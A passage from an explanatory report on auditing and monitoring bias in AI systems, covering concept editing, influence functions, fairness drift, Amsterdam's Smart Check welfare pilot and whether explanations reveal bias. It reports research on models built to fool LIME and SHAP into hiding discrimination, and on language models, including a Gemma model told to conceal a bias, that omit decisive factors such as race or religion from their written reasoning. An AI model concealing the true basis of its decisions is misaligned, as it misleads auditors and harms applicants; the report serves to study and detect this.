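Correcting the models worked within the Boston data. One method gave more weight to the group with the worst results. Another trained a second network to guess the patient's group from the features, and penalised the main model whenever the guess was right. An uncorrected model for enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The corrected models closed that gap with a similar AUC. But for "no finding", the models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, a conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved was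 unavoidable.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate there too, but fairness often didn't carry over. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

Moving a model to another hospital can hurt one group more than another. One model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and ill women equally often at that hospital. When the researchers tested it on the Boston data, the rate of wrongly cleared patients rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. A correction fitted to one hospital's patients and equipment can't account for this, so each buyer needs to test the model on its own patients.

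The published version, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), examines how a developer should choose a model for a new hospital without any data from it. Across 42 tests, choosing the model that encoded the least about the protected attribute gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Measuring encoding is therefore useful for choosing between models, though it can't prove that any one of them is biased. The paper also notes that some attributes should influence a diagnosis, as sex does for breast cancer.

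### Editing a concept inside the model

To find out whether a model uses an attribute, an auditor can change the model's internal representation of it and see whether the decision changes. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, h. The auditor runs it on many examples from two groups and subtracts one group's average list from the other's. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction v that stands for the difference between the groups. The edit moves every case to the same neutral point m along that direction and leaves the rest alone:

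h′ = h + (m − v·h)v

In the tiny model, setting a − b to zero changes the first patient's features from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2. The disease score, a + b, is still 4. If the model had calculated the score as 2a, the edit would have lowered it from 6 to 4 and shown that the score depended on group.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applies this kind of edit to hiring decisions. The researchers gave language models CVs along with realistic details, such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed the bias, and the models' written reasoning didn't reveal it. After the researchers neutralised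 the race and sex directions, the differences were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, and the models kept most of their general ability.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives that the models used the representation, because changing it changed their decisions. The edit also worked when the models inferred race from a candidate's college, which deleting the name would not have prevented. But the researchers could edit only models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Google's Gemma and a Mistral model. They found similar biases in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only those models' developers could make the edit.

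An edit can also mislead. The direction for race may carry related information, such as education, so removing it could change decisions for reasons other than race. Information can also survive in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) cites research on language models in which a concept was erased so that one complex probe couldn't detect it, but others still could. With medical images, a drop in accuracy after erasing age might just mean that age and disease change the same tissue. The paper therefore compares patients of similar ages as well as erasing age information.

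Auditors can also get false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* compared 12 ways of detecting shortcuts in a model's features, using artificial data with shortcuts of known strength. Three reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five detected the weakest real shortcut, so this rule would have missed it.

### Tracing an output to its training examples

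Sometimes an auditor has one suspicious output and wants to know which training cases were responsible. The obvious way to check a case is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for every case would be far too expensive. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect without retraining. The influence of a training case z on the model's error for a new case t is

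−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error on a case, and ∇L describes how that error changes as the model's parameters change. H (not the entropy used earlier) measures how sharply the error over the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive result means giving z more weight would increase the error on t.

Koh and Liang tested this on records of about 20,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 24 children under ten, 3 had returned to hospital. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 had, and the model began to misjudge other children. When they traced one of these mistakes, they found that each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on it as the next most influential patient.

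That was a simple model with a few damaged records. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were often wrong for deep networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used approximations to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A single training passage usually had only a slight effect on an output. A model's association between names and occupations probably comes from many passages too, so an auditor is unlikely to find a few that could be deleted to remove it.

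### Finding groups that nobody named

Slice discovery starts with the model's mistakes, whereas all the other methods for finding biased attributes require someone to name the attribute first. The auditor runs the model on cases with known outcomes, and software groups similar cases on which the model does unusually badly. A person then looks at each group, or slice, to work out what its cases have in common.

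*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients who had already been treated with a chest drain, but only 0.77 for those without one, who still needed a diagnosis. Comparing results by race, sex and age might never have revealed the gap.

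But slice discovery is still unreliable. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their method, *Domino*, on 1,235 slices where they knew a model was failing, and it correctly identified 36%. Some slices will also look bad by chance, so the auditor has to check each one on new cases. Like a comparison of error rates, the method can't find people whose illness is missing from the records.

### What each method needs

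| Method | Access | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | Training data, labels and recorded attributes | Training several small models for each attribute | Skin images, medical notes and intensive-care records |
| Probe | Internal features and each person's group | Training one simple classifier | Medical foundation models, 2026 |
| Concept editing | Weights, and control of the running model | Finding the direction, then repeating the paired tests | Open language models, 2025 |
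| Influence | Weights and training data | Calculating gradients for a very large number of examples | Language models of up to 52 billion parameters, 2023 |
| Slice discovery | Outputs, true outcomes and features from any suitable model | Collecting outcomes and inspecting the slices | Image and other classifiers, 2022 |

Most hospitals and employers buy their models, so slice discovery is often the only one of these methods they can use without the developer's help. A hospital could ask its supplier to run G-AUDIT and share only the scores, which would keep patients' records private. An employer that uses a closed language model could ask for the results of concept editing, but it could check them only by running its own paired tests.

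## How can bias be tracked once the system is in use?

The tests described so far examine a model at one moment, usually before it is in use. Hospitals and public agencies then keep a model for years, while their patients or claimants, staff and records change. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as a change in a model's performance that differs between groups. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, from April 2026, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that discrimination can really be established only after it has occurred.

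### Why a good result may not last

The people a system is used on often change after it is deployed. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, describe a model that issued alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the coronavirus pandemic changed the mix of patients and symptoms, alerts rose by 43% and the model had to be turned off for a time. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) dates the model's shutdown to April 2020.

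Record-keeping changes too, which can affect measures of bias. If a clinic starts testing group B more thoroughly and finds illnesses that both its doctors and its model used to miss, the model's recorded detection rate for group B will fall, although the model is no worse than before. Suppliers also update their models, and an update that improves the average result can widen the gap between groups.

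Finally, staff may follow the software's advice more often for some groups than for others. If doctors act on 90 of 100 warnings about group A but only 50 of 100 about group B, the groups get unequal care even if the model's error rates are the same for both. An organisation can see this only if it records the software's advice and what staff did in response. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that no good benchmarks exist yet for auditing how people use a model's output.

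### Ten years of surgical predictions

The most detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from Davis and colleagues, who studied 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them every quarter until 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged. A program recalibrated the other whenever its predictions for patients as a whole drifted too far from actual outcomes, which happened two to six times per model.

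The original pneumonia model lost accuracy for everyone, but more for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three original models. Recalibration brought that gap almost back to its starting size in the readmission model and partly reversed the widening in the death model, but made no clear difference in the pneumonia model.

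A gap between groups can also close because the model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed. Recalibration mostly improved the estimates for men, who made up 91% of the cases, and the gap widened again. An auditor who tracked only the difference between the groups would have chosen the worse model.

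Whether monitoring detects a bias also depends on the measure used. In 2013 the readmission model had higher overall accuracy for women than for men, but the share of readmissions it caught was 14 percentage points lower for women.

Davis and colleagues built these models for the study, following the design of a well-known surgical risk calculator. No doctor acted on the predictions, so the drift came from changes in patients, care and records, not from how people used the software. The researchers tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual.

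Drift also occurs outside medicine. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment that repeatedly trained and tested the same kind of model on data from different periods to predict long-term unemployment. The fairness measures changed over time even though the design and inputs stayed the same. Organisations that monitor their models have mostly looked at overall performance, which can hide such changes.

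### Choosing a measure and an alarm

An organisation should choose which groups to compare and which measure to use before launch, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure later. The choice of measure depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. For a sepsis alarm, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) recommends comparing missed cases between groups, because each hour of delay in treating septic shock is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. For a score that predicts death in intensive care, false positives are also dangerous, because they can lead doctors to discuss limits on treatment with the family too early.

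The organisation then decides how large a change should trigger an investigation. A common method is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which adds up small excesses so that a slow drift eventually sets off the alarm:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the latest result, such as the percentage of cases missed in one group, and k is the level above which a result increases S. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h. Suppose k is 12.5 and h is 8. If the model misses 11%, 16%, 14% and 17% of a group's cases in four successive quarters, S is 0, 3.5, 5 and 9.5, and the alarm goes off in the fourth quarter, even though no quarter's result would look very worrying alone.

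Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A hospital that tests four groups every month at the usual 5% significance level runs 48 tests a year. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. The hospital can divide the 5% among the 48 tests, which makes each test much stricter. With CUSUM, it can raise the alarm threshold h until the average time between false alarms is acceptably long.

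The right threshold h is hard to know in advance. When Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM on synthetic patient data covering 16 diseases, its false alarms and missed changes depended far more on the simulated patient group than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one group did not work reliably on another. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another hospital's threshold, and should test its own on several periods of past data.

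Some outcomes take months to arrive. *FairCanary* (2021) offers a faster check that compares the distribution of scores in two groups and treats a growing difference as a sign of unfairness. This needs no outcomes, but the scores would also move apart if one group really had become sicker. A growing difference is therefore better treated as a reason to collect outcomes early than as a finding of bias.

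### How many cases does monitoring take?

Suppose a model used to catch 90% of the true cases in a group, and the hospital wants to know whether that share, the sensitivity, has fallen to 85%. It compares the group's results in two periods. The number of true cases it needs from each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases.

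Only patients with the disease count towards this total, because only they can be missed cases. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 13,600 patients from the group. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients, the hospital has to see about 136,000 patients in each period.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True cases needed in the group | Patients in the group | All patients |
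|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 680 | 13,600 | 136,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 70% | 60 | 1,200 | 12,000 |

A hospital with 40,000 patients a year could therefore overlook a doubling of the miss rate in a minority group one time in five, even with a full year's data. Correcting for 48 tests would raise the number of cases needed from 680 to nearly 1,500. Comparing the group with a fixed standard of 90% would take only about 320 cases, but that treats the 90% as exact, when it usually comes from a limited test before launch.

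Even the veterans' data were sparse by this standard. About 3,700 women had operations in an average quarter, and fewer than 90 of them would have developed pneumonia. Ten years of data allowed Davis and colleagues to detect trends, but they still had too few patients to compare racial groups other than Black and white.

A report of "no significant difference" is of little use unless it also gives the smallest difference the audit could have detected. Roy and colleagues found that the size of a gap correlated only moderately (0.56) with how often it was statistically significant in their audit. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap detectable for that comparison raised the correlation to 0.78. Small hospitals can pool their results or monitor over longer periods, but pooling may hide a problem at one hospital, and waiting for more data leaves patients exposed to any problem in the meantime.

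### After an alarm

The first things to check are whether a data feed has broken, a form has changed, or the supplier has updated the model without telling anyone. If none of these explains the alarm, the organisation can compare recent patients with the original ones, have experts re-examine a sample of outcomes, and check whether staff have started treating the advice differently.

Automatic diagnosis of bias can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues tested a tool meant to identify whether a gap came from the model's use of proxies or from faulty labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model's use of proxies had caused the gap, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

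Their tests also compared two repairs that don't require retraining. Setting a separate cut-off for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs, while recalibrating the scores for each group reduced it in only 19. The tests used artificial patients, and separate cut-offs may raise legal problems, but the result is a good reason to test a repair on new cases before relying on it.

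If no repair works, the organisation has to decide whether to withdraw the model. That decision is easier if the organisation has already agreed how large a gap between groups it will accept. It also helps to have agreed what staff will use instead, because the replacement may be biased too.

### When the advice changes the outcomes

If a warning leads doctors to prevent an illness, the warning can later look like a mistake. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 60% risk of serious illness for each of 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B, and treatment halves that risk. As in the earlier example, doctors act on 90 of the warnings about group A and 50 of those about group B.

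| | Treated | Not treated | Became seriously ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 10 | 27 + 6 = 33 |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 15 + 30 = 45 |

The model now seems to exaggerate everyone's risk, especially group A's. If the hospital retrains it on these outcomes without accounting for treatment, patients like those in group A will get lower scores than equally sick patients in group B. Some will then miss the treatment that kept earlier patients well. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's advice alters the data that people later use to judge or retrain it.

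In policing, a feedback loop can instead make a prediction seem more accurate than it is. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published method behind PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many drug crimes, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. They then simulated the loop by assuming that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and the program predicted even more crime in those places.

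The best protection is to collect some outcomes that don't depend on the system's advice. A benefits agency can investigate a few randomly chosen claims alongside the flagged ones, much as the DWP already includes a control group in the cases it gives its staff. A hospital can't withhold effective treatment to collect such outcomes, but it can record who was treated and account for treatment when it evaluates the model.

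### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch officials had reason to be careful because a national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

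The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The main account of the project is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

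Caseworkers normally screened each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. Smart Check was meant to take over the screening. It used 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

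The city wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly, so it compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This is a practical measure because it needs outcomes only for the people who were flagged. Other measures gave a different picture of the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
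| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the new investigations had no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Unusually, the city had also tested its caseworkers, whose errors fell more on women and Dutch nationals.

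The data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the opposite cases. The nationality gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. However, the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

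By the spring of 2023, the city had stated in its national Algorithm Register entry for *Researchworthiness* that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and had promised to monitor it closely.

### The reversal

The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. According to Lighthouse, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed investigating.

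Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the reweighting may have worked only on that data.

The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The pilot was probably too small to show whether the model was biased against women, let alone against smaller groups.

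The sources also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed the same applications. In the city's own, more favourable summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

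In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

### Was stopping the right decision?

Some critics had opposed the project long before the pilot. The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients and their advocates, objected in March 2022 that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the problem could not be fixed, because reweighting by nationality, for example, could still leave migrant women worse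 off, and correcting that could leave a problem in some smaller group. He also concluded that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk, and asked why it didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objected that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why the city held software to a higher standard than people, when it had made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias. A month before Groot Wassink stopped the project, the city's executive had argued in a letter to its auditors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), that bias in human decisions was at least as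 hard to detect as bias in algorithms in general.

The defenders are right that the caseworkers were not neutral, but this justifies replacing them only if the model does better, and the pilot gave no clear evidence that the model was fairer. Another year of testing might have provided that evidence, though with about 1,600 applications per pilot, it would have taken a long time to learn much about small groups. The city could have kept testing without consequences for applicants, as it had in the first test. It also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed this several times.

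## Do explanations help people notice a learned bias?

Monitoring needs hundreds or thousands of cases to detect a disparity, but the doctor or loan officer who uses a system sees each recommendation as soon as it arrives. If the system also showed the reasons for a recommendation, the user might notice a bad reason and overrule the recommendation. Regulators have called for explanations in medical AI in the hope that this will happen. Explanations can only help in this way if they reveal the bias and the user then acts on what they reveal, and experiments have found problems with both steps.

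### How software explains a score

The usual explanation of a risk score is a feature attribution, which divides the score among the model's inputs. If the model is a weighted sum, each input's share follows directly from its weight. A complex model has no such weights, so the software has to estimate each share by changing the inputs and measuring how the score changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes the two best-known ways of doing this.

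LIME makes many altered copies of one person's case and has the model score each of them. It then looks for a simple weighted sum, g, that gives roughly the same scores as the model, f. It chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) gives more weight to copies that are close to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs. The weights in g are the explanation.

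SHAP also fits a weighted sum, but it uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the inputs. Suppose a hiring model gives the average applicant 50 points. It gives 70 to someone known only to have long experience, 44 to someone known only to be a woman, and 60 to an experienced woman. If experience is counted first, it adds 20 points and being a woman then subtracts 10. In the other order, being a woman subtracts 6 and experience then adds 16. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives +18 for experience and −8 for being a woman. These add up to 10, the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

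A recruiter who saw the −8 would have good reason to distrust the score. But an attribution can list only the model's inputs. The hypothetical lender's model had just one, the applicant's district. It scored everyone in the West at 30%, against an average of 37.5%, so the explanation for a rejected applicant there would be "district: −7.5 points". This is accurate, but it would reveal the bias only to a loan officer who knows which group lives in the West.

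### Biased models with harmless explanations

An attribution can also be wrong. Slack and colleagues used the COMPAS data, records of German borrowers and statistics on American communities to build models that decided purely by race or sex. They then modified them so that LIME and SHAP generally attributed the decisions to harmless inputs, even though the models still discriminated against real people in the same way.

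This is possible because both methods test a model on altered cases, many of which don't resemble any real person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model may behave differently on these cases than on actual applicants, so an explanation built from them can be misleading.

Slack and colleagues set out to deceive the explanation methods. Their experiment means that a regulator shouldn't accept attributions as proof that a model ignores race, though it isn't evidence that any supplier has deceived explanation methods. Comparing selection rates among real applicants would still have exposed their models. *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt to make the explanations harder to fool.

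### What language models leave out of their reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may omit a factor that affected the decision, even though it looks more informative than a list of weights. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) call such an omission an unverbalised bias and define it by two conditions. First, changing the factor must shift decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other, according to McNemar's test. Second, the model must cite the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs of answers where the decision changed.

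Their broad definition of citing a factor includes paraphrasing it or dismissing it as irrelevant, but not merely repeating a fact from the application.

An ordinary paired test requires someone to think of the factor first. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step by having a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest what might influence a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers. For each suggestion, another model wrote two versions of every application, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed it. A third model checked whether the versions differed in other ways, and this check eliminated 42% of the suggested factors.

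The tested model first answered the original applications, and the researchers dropped any factor it cited in more than 30% of its answers. They tested the remaining factors on larger and larger batches of paired applications. They stopped testing a factor early if its effect was already clear or was unlikely to become significant, which saved about a third of the queries. Because they tested dozens of factors on each model, they used a much stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%.

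They applied this method to seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview applicants for a software job, approve loans and admit students to university. The method found 52 unverbalised biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. These are some of them:

| Change to the application | Model and task | Rise in acceptance rate | Flipped pairs in which the model cited it |
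|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority instead of majority | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Formal instead of casual wording | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Woman instead of man | Gemini 2.5 Flash, university | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish added | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Minority instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 points | 12.4% |

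All the sex biases favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity biases favoured minorities. The effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 points, while Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points with the same CVs. Written reasoning seems to reduce the bias, and the strict tests also filter out some real effects, which may explain the difference.

### The same debt, described in two ways

In one of the loan tests, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer mentioned religion as a reason.

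Another applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected it, citing an income that was suspicious for a janitor and possible fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved it, citing his strong income.

A loan officer who read only one of these answers would probably find it reasonable, because high debt and an implausible income are both good reasons to refuse a loan. The problem is visible only when the two answers are compared, and a real applicant submits only one application.

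A single pair is still weak evidence, because the researchers set the models to vary their answers and ran each version only once, so some decisions would have flipped anyway. This makes the 30% threshold more lenient than it looks. In the religion test, the reported effect and p-value imply that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, and that flips in favour of the minority religion outnumbered the rest by about 93. If chance flips were equally common in both directions, religion may have caused only about a quarter of the flips. A model that cited religion every time it mattered could therefore have stayed below 30%. The actual figure was 12.4%, which suggests the model left religion out in at least half the cases where it made the difference.

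The ethnicity test is much more convincing. By the same calculation, about 150 pairs flipped, and the model favoured the minority applicant in roughly 120 of them. It cited ethnicity in fewer than 2% of the flipped pairs.

### How reliable is the method?

To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a Gemma model to favour or penalise certain applicants, and told it either to hide this or state it openly. The method found 85% of the hidden biases, always with the right direction, and correctly excluded all the open ones. The step that decides whether a model has cited a factor is less reliable, agreeing with human annotators 84% of the time. It mostly erred by counting a factor as cited when it was not, so the method probably missed some unstated biases.

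A model can also pass this test by mentioning demographics often. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok noted applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant. This counts as citing the factor, so the method excludes it even if it affected the decision. Largely for this reason, the method found no unverbalised biases in Grok's university admissions decisions, but Grok may still have treated applicants unequally.

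The method can't find a factor that nobody suggests, and the results may not apply to current models. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences between groups in five newer models, but they didn't look for effects of formal wording or extra languages, which are the kind of effect this method is best at finding.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. For instance, an employer might be able to defend a preference for Spanish speakers if the job involved Spanish-speaking customers, but the job description in this case didn't mention languages.

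Even if a model always gave its true reasons, a bias would be hard to find by reading its explanations. An effect of 3 percentage points changes about 3 decisions in 100, so a person who reads one explanation at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern.

### When people see the bias in the explanation

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) examined how people respond when an explanation does show the bias. The researchers asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers had invented each applicant's sex and university. They had also trained the model to be biased, so it predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw a model that used the applicant's sex, and others saw one that marked down graduates of women's colleges.

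A bar chart of each input's influence helped people realise that the first model was unfair. It didn't help them see that the second was, because they had to connect the college to the applicant's sex themselves. With both models, though, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who saw only the prediction. Some participants adopted the model's bias against women's colleges, including one who wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

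The explanations also made people's predictions more accurate by the researchers' measure. This is a weak defence of the explanations, because the researchers had assigned the applicants' sex so that women repaid late more often than men, which made people who followed the bias more likely to be right.

After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who had seen colleges also learned which ones had mostly female students. People without the chart didn't decide any more fairly after this. People with the chart began to approve more women, and in the college version the gap between men and women narrowed significantly. But people who had both the chart and the warning still decided no more fairly than people who had neither, so the warning seems mainly to have undone the harm caused by the chart.

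The participants weren't bankers, and in every version of the experiment they were fairer than the model on its own. But the results show that recognising a model is unfair doesn't always mean resisting its advice.

### Do people read the explanations?

Many people barely look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who received it didn't follow it.

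Spillner and colleagues admit that this was a poor test of whether people were taking the task seriously, because it came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally spent about half as long on a suggestion when it agreed with them than when it didn't. The advice raised their overall accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, and those who decided quickly did about as well as the rest.

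Skipping the explanation when you agree with a recommendation saves time but makes bias harder to notice. A recruiter who shares the model's bias will agree with its biased recommendations and so give them the least attention.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. An American experiment in 2022 and early 2023 tested whether explanations protect clinicians against it. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states. They reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

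Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with an explanation, which was an image meant to show what had influenced the model. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with an explanation.

The difference of about 2 points between the two biased versions was not significant, and the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

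Explanations may not add much even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant.

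### Recruiters' choices follow the recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how much of a racial bias passes from software to the person using it. They analysed the choices of 528 online participants, who had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. Anyone who avoided the unqualified fifth candidate therefore had to favour one group.

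The researchers invented the recommendations. Moderately biased ones copied the preferences of three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested, or reversed them. Severely biased ones recommended candidates from only one group. For well-paid jobs, the results were as follows:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
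| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

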